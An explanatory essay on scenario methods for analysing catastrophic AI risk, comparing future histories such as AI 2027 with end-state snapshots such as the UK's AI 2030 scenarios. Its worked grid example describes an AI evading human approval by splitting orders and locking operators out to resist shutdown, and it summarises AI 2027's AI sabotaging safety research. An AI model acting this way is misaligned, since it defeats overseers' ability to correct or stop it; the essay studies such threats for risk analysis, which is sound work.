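# Scenario forms for analysing catastrophic risk from advanced AI

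## What scenarios are and the two basic ways to write them

A scenario describes a possible future to help people think or make decisions. It need not be a prediction. Military planners, oil companies and governments have written scenarios since the mid-twentieth century. People who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe write them too, largely because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to learn from.

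Scenarios come in two basic forms. A future history tells a dated sequence of events, each following from the last. *AI 2027*, a widely read story of AI systems taking over AI research, is an example. An end-state snapshot, such as each of the UK government's AI scenarios, describes the world at one future date and only implies how it came about.

Scenario scholars often complain that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. Spaniol and Rowland (2019) tested this complaint in *Defining scenario* by collecting 77 published definitions and counting how often words appeared in them. The definitions generally agreed that a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces that shape it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. They agreed less on what a scenario describes. "Event" appeared 17 times and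 "state" 12 times, which roughly corresponds to the split between histories and snapshots.

### From Kahn to Shell

The history is the older of the two forms. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the word "scenario" from Hollywood. According to Spaniol and Rowland, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

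*The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn co-founded, describes how scenarios help analysts. They force analysts to work through details that an abstract argument lets them skip. They give a feel for the branch points, where a critical choice could send the story two or more ways. They can also stand in for case histories where real cases are scarce. The author concedes that scenarios may do little or nothing to help with the possibilities they leave out.

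Royal Dutch Shell became known in the field for comparing several contrasting futures. Wack (1985), the former head of the company's business environment planning, describes in *Scenarios* how this approach developed. Shell's 1965 planning system relied on forecasts and assumed that existing trends would continue. An early trial in France produced four futures by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. These futures were little help with decisions, and Shell's top managers could not use the first company-wide set either. The planners made progress only when they studied what each oil-producing country wanted and separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain.

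The usual account is that this work prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis. Andersson (2020), who went through the scenario archives for *Ghost in a Shell*, is sceptical. She argues that management writers turned the episode into a myth, and that Shell also used its scenarios to promote a future for oil without limits while oil-producing states and environmentalists were both insisting on limits. The method's most famous success is therefore weak evidence that scenarios can be used to predict events, and better evidence that they can be used for advocacy. The same may be true of AI scenarios published by companies or campaign groups.

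### Forecasts and threat models

A scenario describes an event, such as a major AI-enabled cyberattack, or the world after it. Unlike a forecast, such as "a 20 percent chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack by 2030", it has no probability unless somebody attaches one. A scenario has to be plausible, but *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) takes that to mean only that it can happen, and treats every scenario in a set as equally plausible.

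*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, explains why planners want both forecasts and scenarios. An official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance still knows very little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on the odds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) deliberately separates writing scenarios from estimating their probability. In its scheme, one team describes catastrophes in detail (its example is a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta), insurers and risk analysts estimate the probability and the losses, and each side's work then refines the other's.

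A threat model describes how a particular harm could arise. Dougherty and Pfau, in *Threat Models (AI)*, call it a story of how a risk plays out. It resembles a scenario but has a narrower subject. A set of scenarios can include a future in which nothing goes wrong, as Shell's did, and a single scenario can describe elections, prices or a recovery that play no part in causing the harm. Some researchers expect more of a threat model. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, wants it to explain both how people build powerful AI and how that AI leads to catastrophe, since a remedy has to work on the systems that actually get built.

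Regulators sometimes use "scenario" for what is effectively a threat model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code for AI providers requires "risk scenarios" that illustrate how each risk could occur in real conditions.

### Films and photos

The standard statement of the two forms is in *An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which examined about 70 scenario studies and drew up 14 characteristics for comparing them. One of these, "temporal nature", distinguishes chain scenarios from snapshot scenarios. Chain scenarios are "like films" and follow a path of development to an end state, while snapshot scenarios are "like photos" and show the end state but leave the processes behind it implicit. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) gives "future histories" as another name for chain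 scenarios.

A history also describes the world at its final date, but that description tends to be thin because most of the text follows a few actors and the order in which they act. A snapshot covers only one date, so it can describe more of the world at that time, including courts, power stations and household budgets.

Unlike a snapshot, a history tests whether its end state can be reached from the present. A program by Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrates this. It models six countries, which form 15 pairs, and each pair can be at war or at peace. That gives 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768, conceivable end states. When the program also had to find a path of at most five events from the situation on 1 January 2021, it returned eight. That figure depends entirely on which events the modellers allowed, so it measures nothing about the real world. Still, a writer of snapshots could have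 picked any of the 32,768 without noticing that most had no short path leading to them. Histories have an equally common problem, which is that they follow only one path when many may lead to the same end state.

### Two other choices that look like the same one

People often confuse the form of a scenario with the direction in which its author worked. Van Notten and colleagues list these as separate characteristics. An author can start from the present and reason forwards, or start from a set end and ask what must have come before it, which is called backcasting. Either direction can produce either form:

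| | Forwards from the present | From a set end |
|---|---|---|
| Future history | Follow today's AI agents year by year and see where they lead | Assume that AI systems control the banks in 2040 and write the steps that led there |
| End-state snapshot | Carry present trends forward to 2035 and describe that year | Assume that a treaty limiting AI holds in 2035 and describe the world that keeps it |

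Scenarios can also be descriptive, exploring what might happen, or normative, built around a judgement of what ought to happen. Van Notten and colleagues cite a Dutch study with a normative scenario explicitly meant to show that economic growth and environmental protection could go together. In principle, either kind can fit in any cell of the table.

However, a scenario's direction is related to whether it is normative. Van Notten and colleagues call backcasting "invariably normative" because they have in mind planners who work back from a future they want. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* also allows planners to work back from a future they want to avoid, which is what analysts of catastrophe nearly always do. Someone who works backwards from an AI takeover has made a value judgement in choosing that end, but the resulting story may not recommend anything.

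Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, instead sort scenarios by the user's question. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can a specific target be reached?" They accept that "scenario" covers both states and developments, so each of their three types can take either form. They count predictive work as scenario work because many practitioners do, but admit that Kahn and Wiener would have objected.

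### The vocabulary of AI catastrophe

Three outcomes come up again and again in scenarios about advanced AI.

- **Takeover** means that AI systems gain control over decisive resources or institutions against human wishes, suddenly or gradually. Example: the AI agents that run a country's payment system refuse every instruction to hand it back.
- **Misuse** means that people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. Example: a terrorist group uses a chatbot's help to make and release a dangerous virus.
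- **Lock-in** means that a set of values, rulers or institutions becomes so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time. Example: a dictator replaces soldiers and police with obedient machines, and no uprising or coup can succeed for centuries.

The categories overlap. A dictator who uses AI to seize power has misused it, and may then lock in their rule. But concentrated power is not always locked in, since a regime could collapse after five years.

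A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Misalignment can cause a takeover, but it can also have lesser effects, such as a system cheating on a test. Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, summarises the usual contrast as humans using AIs to do bad things versus AIs deciding by themselves to do them, and then argues for dropping it. Others still classify scenarios by intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and divides them first by whether anyone intended the killing, whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. This helps to separate misuse from takeover, although a takeover need not kill anyone, and a gradual one may happen without any human or AI having planned it.

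Take-off is a period of very rapid growth in AI capability, usually because AI systems are doing the AI research. Its speed determines how far apart the dates in a history are. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation speeds up the research that follows. Under a wide range of assumptions, it may take a few years rather than decades to go from AI that slightly accelerates research to AI that can replace researchers. The inputs are highly uncertain, especially how quickly AI can take over research tasks.

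Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes, or even on which outcomes are possible. The Hudson Institute text compares it with gambling. A player with fair dice can work out the odds, but under deep uncertainty the player may not know how many dice there are or what counts as winning. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that catastrophic AI risk largely fits this description, since experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of their key quantities.

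### One event, written twice

Suppose that a government loses control of its electricity grid to an AI system. As a future history, the event might read like this:

1. March 2029: After a winter of blackouts, the grid operator installs an AI system to balance supply and demand. Engineers approve each of its orders.
2. October 2029: The orders come too fast to read, so the regulator drops the approval step for any order under 200 megawatts.
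3. June 2030: The operator closes its manual control room and lets most of the engineers go.
4. February 2031: The system starts splitting large orders into pieces under 200 megawatts, which no engineer sees.
5. August 2031: An auditor notices, and the regulator orders a shutdown. The system locks the operator out.
6. September 2031: The government withdraws the shutdown order, because too few people remain who can run the grid by hand.

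As an end-state snapshot, dated December 2031, it might read like this:

1. An AI system runs the national grid, and no human approves its orders.
2. The country has 40 engineers who could run the grid by hand. It would need 600.
3. The system supplies its own data centres first, hospitals second and everyone else afterwards.
4. Parliament has stopped passing energy laws that the system would refuse to carry out.
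5. Two neighbouring countries depend on the grid's exports and oppose any attempt to switch the system off.
6. Most households have noticed nothing, since bills are down and blackouts are rare.

| Question | Future history | End-state snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions let control slip? | The 200-megawatt rule and the closed control room | No answer |
| How long did the government have after the first warning? | About a month | No answer |
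| What would it take to regain control? | More engineers, but no hint how many | 560 more engineers, and a deal with the neighbours |
| Who would resist a shutdown? | Only the system itself | The neighbours, and perhaps households with lower bills |
| Could the same result come about another way? | No answer | Probably, but it names no route |
| How likely is any of this? | No answer | No answer |

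A regulator deciding today whether to waive human approval would learn more from the history, while a ministry working out how many engineers to keep in reserve would learn more from the snapshot. Advice based on the snapshot might hold even if the situation arose in a quite different way.

The snapshot also doesn't show what kind of catastrophe this is. Suppose the chief executive of the company that made the system had secretly ordered the lockout to gain a hold over the government. All six lines of the snapshot could stay the same, but the event would be misuse, and better training of the AI system would not have prevented it. Neither the snapshot nor the history shows whether the event is also lock-in. To show that, the history would have to continue for decades, or the snapshot would need a much later date.

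## Writing a future history

A writer can build a future history one period at a time, starting from the present and asking at each step what would happen next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented example. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced it.

"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents can do almost all of its programming, and China steals the model. Over the rest of the year each generation of AI builds a better one, until OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks a memo, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In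 the "race" ending, OpenBrain does not slow down. By 2030 AI systems run almost everything, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer kind of AI, and humanity survives.

### The procedure

1. Fix the starting facts: who has which AI systems, how much computing power they own, what the law allows.
2. Extend the trends that people already measure, such as computing power, revenue and the length of task that AI can complete.
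3. Write the first period, usually a few months or a year, and from then on treat it as having happened.
4. Ask what each actor would do next, given what it wants and what it has just seen.
5. Write the next period, and carry on until the story reaches an ending.
6. Throw the draft away and write it again, because the later periods will have exposed mistakes in the earlier ones.
7. Find the decisions on which the outcome turned, and continue the story from there in a different way.

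Kokotajlo had already tried the core of this method on his own in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and so on. He chose to work forwards because most authors, he argued, arrange their stories to reach an ending they already know, and real events don't unfold that way.

Kokotajlo had a team and more than a year to write *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, describes the work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them livelier. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on to an ending, then scrapped it all and started again. They also ran about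 25 tabletop exercises (war games played around a table) and took comments from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical AI work.

The war games help with the fourth step. A writer working alone can easily leave a rival government inactive for the sake of the plot, but a player in that government's role will usually do something. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If one of them hasn't, the writer should explain why.

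*AI 2027* also came with several supporting forecasts, but Lifland told AXRP that the story was only partly based on them. Dean finished most of the computing forecast early, and the team copied its numbers into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and picked the most likely, although Lifland recalls giving it only about 10 or 20 percent. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late, when moving the story to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The team used these forecasts partly to space out the milestones, but mostly to explain the reasoning behind dates it had already chosen.

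Lifland also warns that choosing the likeliest outcome at every step can produce an unlikely history. Suppose that some drastic event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. He thinks that *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events and that the team perhaps should have sampled more of them, though he admits that critics will seize on whichever one the writer includes.

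The team wrote the race ending first, without choosing an outcome in advance. They worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were, and after several attempts they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They assumed success for this branch, which made it closer to backcasting. For a while they tried to write a version in which humanity survives even if making the AI safe takes much longer than two or three months, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic, so the published version depends on luck.

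### What the sequence shows

Working out the order of events can show that preparations need to start earlier than anyone had planned. While drafting a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could replace programmers. The writers then realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking compliance, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and also changed their own policy priorities.

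A history also shows how actors' decisions influence one another. In *AI 2027*, the theft of the model shrinks OpenBrain's lead over China to a few months. Slowing down then looks more dangerous, so the company hands more research to its AI, which makes the AI more capable and harder to check. Each decision makes sense to the people who make it, but together the decisions leave no time to find out whether the AI is safe.

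A history may be most useful to a policymaker for showing the last moment at which an action still works. In the race ending, that moment is the committee's vote. After it, the AI designs its successors to share its own goals, and the government and company come to depend on them. By 2030 humans may still formally approve decisions, but they have no real power to refuse, so a rule requiring human approval, which could have mattered in 2027, is useless. The team tried and failed to write a believable long pause, which suggests that a longer pause would need groundwork before the vote, perhaps security good enough to prevent the theft. All this depends on the assumed speed of events, since the committee could vote again if the take-off lasted ten years.

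Writing a scenario can raise questions the writer would not otherwise have considered. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says he thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only because his 2021 story had reached the point where millions of people were asking them.

### How the 2021 story turned out

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The scenario describes chatbots, AI systems that write notes to themselves before answering (a technique now called chain of thought), groups of models that call on one another, and a fight over chips between the United States and China. An outside reader broke the chapters on 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and graded them in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

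| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the individual grades are rough. But accuracy clearly fell as the claims looked further ahead, from 7 of 9 correct in the first year to 7 of 16 in the third. The grader also had the impression that claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society.

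In Asterisk, Kokotajlo reviewed his own predictions. His biggest miss was expecting AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026. He now thinks he was probably wrong, although he points out that covert influence is hard to measure. He also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy at expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close in 2022.

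One of his correct predictions was that useful AI assistants would arrive around 2026, but he was wrong about the training method. In his story, developers train language models on games, whereas real companies used coding, mathematics and web research. This error matters because a future history is meant to describe how events lead to an outcome.

There is also hardly anything to compare the story with. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to produce an equally detailed and more accurate history written in 2021, and he knew of no rival when he wrote his own. People remember this one partly because it did well, and one good result can't show how often the method works.

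### How AI 2027 has done so far

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo explain how a future history can also be used for forecasting. Forecasters write a detailed trajectory, then wait to see whether events roughly follow it. If they do, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story and shift the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

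In February 2026 the AI 2027 team estimated that progress on its numerical predictions for 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and found most of its qualitative predictions on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, against a predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The leading American companies were 0 to 2 months apart, whereas the scenario put the fictional company OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead.

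The story begins in April 2025 and its take-off fills 2027, starting after 21 months and ending after 33. At 65 percent of that pace, the take-off would start after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end after about 51, in mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the take-off to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65 percent figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so the results were averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75 percent, and taking their median gives 84 percent.

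Second Thoughts, a blog, objected from the other side that the figure relied on weak proxies, while "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, had scored only 17 percent. The objection is serious because uplift drives the rest of the plot. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that the score mainly reflected a change of mind about the starting point. After *AI 2027* came out, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The project therefore lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, which left its estimate for the end of the year at about its original figure for the beginning. On this account, there was real progress during 2025, and the grade was arguably too harsh.

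The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The table gives Kokotajlo's median for each milestone, the date by which he thought there was an even chance of reaching it. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do practically any intellectual work.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
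|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| February 2026 | AI can replace a leading company's programmers | 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI can replace a leading company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | During 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's forecast earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's. The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

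Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance. Their earliest new median, February 2027, came from keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate. Their latest date, mid-2028, came from extrapolating the speed-ups that AI company staff reported for themselves. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. The results also depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

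### Most likely year and median

*AI 2027* takes its date from its authors' most likely year, or mode, but their medians were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45 percent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50 percent. The forecaster gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving after 2027.

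Forecasts of when a new technology will arrive often have a long tail of late dates. AGI, for example, could be decades away, but the forecast can't extend earlier than the present. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and research staff will probably slow in later years, which lengthens the tail.

Kokotajlo's median forecast matched the story when the team began writing. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and that the team kept 2027 as the most likely year. He advised people to read the story as a fast scenario, but many didn't. When the team published later dates, Antena 3 told Romanian readers that the end was coming later, in an article headlined *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. The article itself quotes a post by Kokotajlo on X, which says that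 the team's estimates were already later than 2027 at publication and had since moved a little later. A writer who puts the most likely year in the title should expect such headlines, and would do well to print the median next to it.

### What early accuracy says about the catastrophe

The two endings of *AI 2027* are identical until the committee votes, so events that match the story up to that point cannot show which ending is more likely. Good grades for its 2025 predictions are evidence about the pace of AI progress, and the November estimate is evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which both endings require. Neither is much evidence of whether a superintelligent system would want to kill anyone.

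The later chapters also rely on predictions that can't be made by extending a trend, as forecasts of revenue or computing power can. These include the goals of a future AI, how a committee acts under pressure and the terms of a treaty. Kokotajlo's weakest predictions in 2021 were about society, and the second half of *AI 2027* depends heavily on what institutions do. He told Asterisk that although *AI 2027* extends fewer years into the future than his earlier story, it covers more technological changes, which should make it harder to get right.

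Kokotajlo ended his 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, at 2026 because he found the next chapter difficult to write. In a later comment on the story, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. Many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had apparently found the published part about right. They could agree with him about every year up to 2026 and still expect a completely different 2027, so we cannot tell from the story's accuracy up to 2026 who was right about later years.

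### Disputes over the model

The date of the take-off in *AI 2027* depends on when AI can fully automate programming. To estimate this, Lifland and his colleagues started with METR's "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. They extended the trend to estimate when the time horizon would reach the level needed to replace programmers.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. On an exponential trend, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms and data. Lifland thinks that each doubling probably takes less than the one before. If the first takes *d* orders of magnitude of effective compute (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), and each later one takes *r* times as much as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

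*d*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

The first doubling of the time horizon requires compute growth *d*, and each later doubling requires *r* times as much as the one before. When *r* is below 1, infinitely many doublings require a total of only *d*/(1 − *r*), so the time horizon becomes infinite after 10*d* if *r* = 0.9 and after 100*d* if *r* = 0.99. A small change in *r*, which nobody can measure directly, can therefore move the date by years.

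Lifland defended the accelerating curve on the AXRP podcast by arguing that AI will eventually beat the best humans at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, who worked at METR at the time, asked why this should happen in 2027 rather than 2053. Lifland said this was perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set *r* partly to fit past data and partly from his own sense that moving from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. In his original model, he gave the accelerating curve a probability of 45 percent, the exponential 45 percent and something slower 10 percent. By 2026 he gave the accelerating curve 90 percent.

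Filan also questioned METR's measure because its human times come from people who succeeded at a task, so the measure doesn't account for how many would have failed. If only one person in 10,000 could do a task in an hour, an AI that managed it 30 percent of the time would still fall short of a one-hour horizon. Lifland agreed, though he doubted that many of METR's testers had failed in practice.

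In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which time horizon would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, where 1 means no speed-up. They subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extend the trend. The graph they shared in 2025 also showed the wrong curve. METR's time horizon for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but 1.04 times the pace predicted by a correct one.

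The second half of the argument is that AI goes from automated programming to superintelligence in about a year. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects defended this claim against a sceptical post, while calling *AI 2027* "quite aggressive". By the commenter's reasoning, unassisted humans might need about five years to get from AI that can do all the programming to AI that can do all the research. To fit that into six months, AI would have to speed up progress tenfold on average. Lifland thinks the feedback from AI doing AI research could be strong enough for this, but he accepts that further research brings diminishing returns and that nobody knows how quickly they diminish.

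Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, doubts that society can change so fast. He told the Guardian, as Antena 3 reported, that AI performance is patchy and that the "enormous inertia" of the real world will delay any complete transformation. Kokotajlo replied to a similar point in Asterisk that AI has spread faster than he predicted in 2021, when he expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots by 2026. This answers Murray on software but works less well for the race ending, in which robots build more robots from 2028 on, because the one physical build-out Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, the chip factories, ran late.

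The critics were right that the model was unreliable, but its largest known error in 2026 was predicting too little acceleration. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test such models, vary their assumptions and compare their predictions with events, as already happens with climate models. For now the model's creators do most of this themselves, in public.

### Blind spots

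A future history follows one path, and the real future will almost certainly take another. The AI Futures Project accepts this and plans to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points to cover more possibilities. But each history takes a lot of work, and the two endings of *AI 2027* share the same company, theft and timetable. They show what follows from a single decision and do not cover most of the alternatives.

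Readers also can't tell how confident the writer is in each sentence. The company's growth in computing power and the exact goals of its AI appear in the same assured tone, although the team based the first on a trend and thought the second no more than about 20 percent likely. The text also doesn't mark which details the plot depends on. A critic might spend a page on the biological weapon, which Lifland regards as one of many methods misaligned AI could use, and overlook the speed of AI research, which the whole plot depends on. The authors agree that probabilities are awkward to read in a story, so they put theirs in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements, which helps the few people who open them. A writer could also list, at the end of each period, the two or three claims that would change the ending if they were false.

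The authors think anchoring on one story may be the biggest risk of writing a future history. People, including the writer, tend to find a future more likely once they have pictured it in detail. The authors advise recommending only policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

Slow change is harder to fit into a dated story, which needs something to happen on each date. A review in Observer (2026) criticises *AI 2027* for delaying economic disruption until the end of 2026, even though AI was already eroding entry-level jobs. It cites unemployment of 5.7 percent among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, against 4.4 percent overall, though AI may explain only part of that gap. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, raises a more fundamental worry in tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian report. He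 describes the real problem as a gradual loss of human control, in which AI that now writes emails on request may later decide for itself what to write and send. A scenario about this process would have no distinct event to date, such as a theft, vote or leaked memo.

Kokotajlo tried to write about slow social change in 2021, and his passages on propaganda were his biggest forecasting error. Leaving slow change out may therefore sometimes be prudent, but the reader then sees a world in which nothing important happens between events. The *AI 2027* website partly makes up for this with a panel of numbers that changes as the reader scrolls. A scenario about the electricity grid slipping out of human control could similarly track the number of engineers who can still run it by hand.

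## Building a set of end-state snapshots

The writer of a set of snapshots mainly has to choose which worlds to describe, whereas the writer of a future history has to decide what happens next. The choice is necessary because a handful of open questions can combine in dozens of ways, and few readers will study more than about five worlds. Most methods list the open questions first and then cut down the combinations.

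### The procedure

1. List everything that might shape the outcome, and keep the factors that are both important and hard to predict. These are the critical uncertainties.
2. Turn each one into an axis by describing two plausible extremes at the chosen date.
3. Cross the axes, so that every combination of ends becomes a candidate world.
4. Remove the combinations that cannot hold together.
5. Pick a few of the survivors that contrast with one another.
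6. Write each one up, putting back the detail that the axes left out.

The middle part of this procedure is called morphological analysis, which means listing the possible values of several factors and then discarding the combinations that make no sense.

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, worked through these steps in 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) groups 27 smaller uncertainties into five: how capable AI is, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It then describes two ends for each. At the "controlled" end of the access axis, for example, big technology companies own most of the leading systems, while at the "open" end start-ups and open-source developers matter more and people run AI on their own machines.

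Five axes with two ends each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every end with every other and threw out combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting. The office admits that two-ended axes are unrealistically crude. It used them only to reduce the number of combinations, and scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5.

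### Why the team compared pairs

Suppose the experts agree that AI of low capability can't be in heavy use. This rules out one pair of ends on two of the five axes. The other three axes can each take either end, so the exclusion removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 32 combinations. There are 10 ways to choose two axes and four pairs of ends for each choice, which makes 40 possible pairs. Two exclusions can remove at most 16 combinations, so a team that excludes only pairs would need at least three exclusions to get from 32 to 13.

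Checking pairs of scores instead of full combinations saves much more work when the scales are finer. Six axes scored from 1 to 5 give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but only 15 × 25 = 375 pairs, because there are 15 pairs of axes and each has 25 possible pairs of scores. Excluding one pair of scores rules out the 5⁴ = 625 combinations that contain it.

Some contradictions appear only when three values are combined. Very capable AI is compatible with few job losses if hardly anyone uses it, and heavy use is compatible with few job losses if the AI can only assist people. Very capable AI is also compatible with heavy use. But a world with all three needs a special explanation, such as laws that keep humans in most jobs, and a team that checks only pairs will not see the need for one. Checking every set of three values on six five-point axes would take 2,500 judgements, so in practice a team would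 check only the suspicious sets.

### The 2026 revision

The office built its first set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts might soon become outdated. The low end of the capability axis described AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026, AI had already passed that level, with agents carrying out long tasks on their own.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, gives several reasons for the rewrite. METR's time horizon for leading AI systems had risen from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The largest technology companies had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth.

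*Updating scenarios* (Van den Berg, Scholten and colleagues, 2021) divides a scenario into four layers: its basic framework, storyline, industry details and numbers. A small short-term change may affect only the numbers, while a new long-term trend can undermine the framework. In these terms, the UK kept most of its framework and replaced nearly everything in the other layers. The main change to the axes was to separate job displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. That made six axes, each scored from 1 to 5. The office also tied the scale to the present, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

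| 2026 scenario | Closest in the 2023 set | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | None | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
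| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

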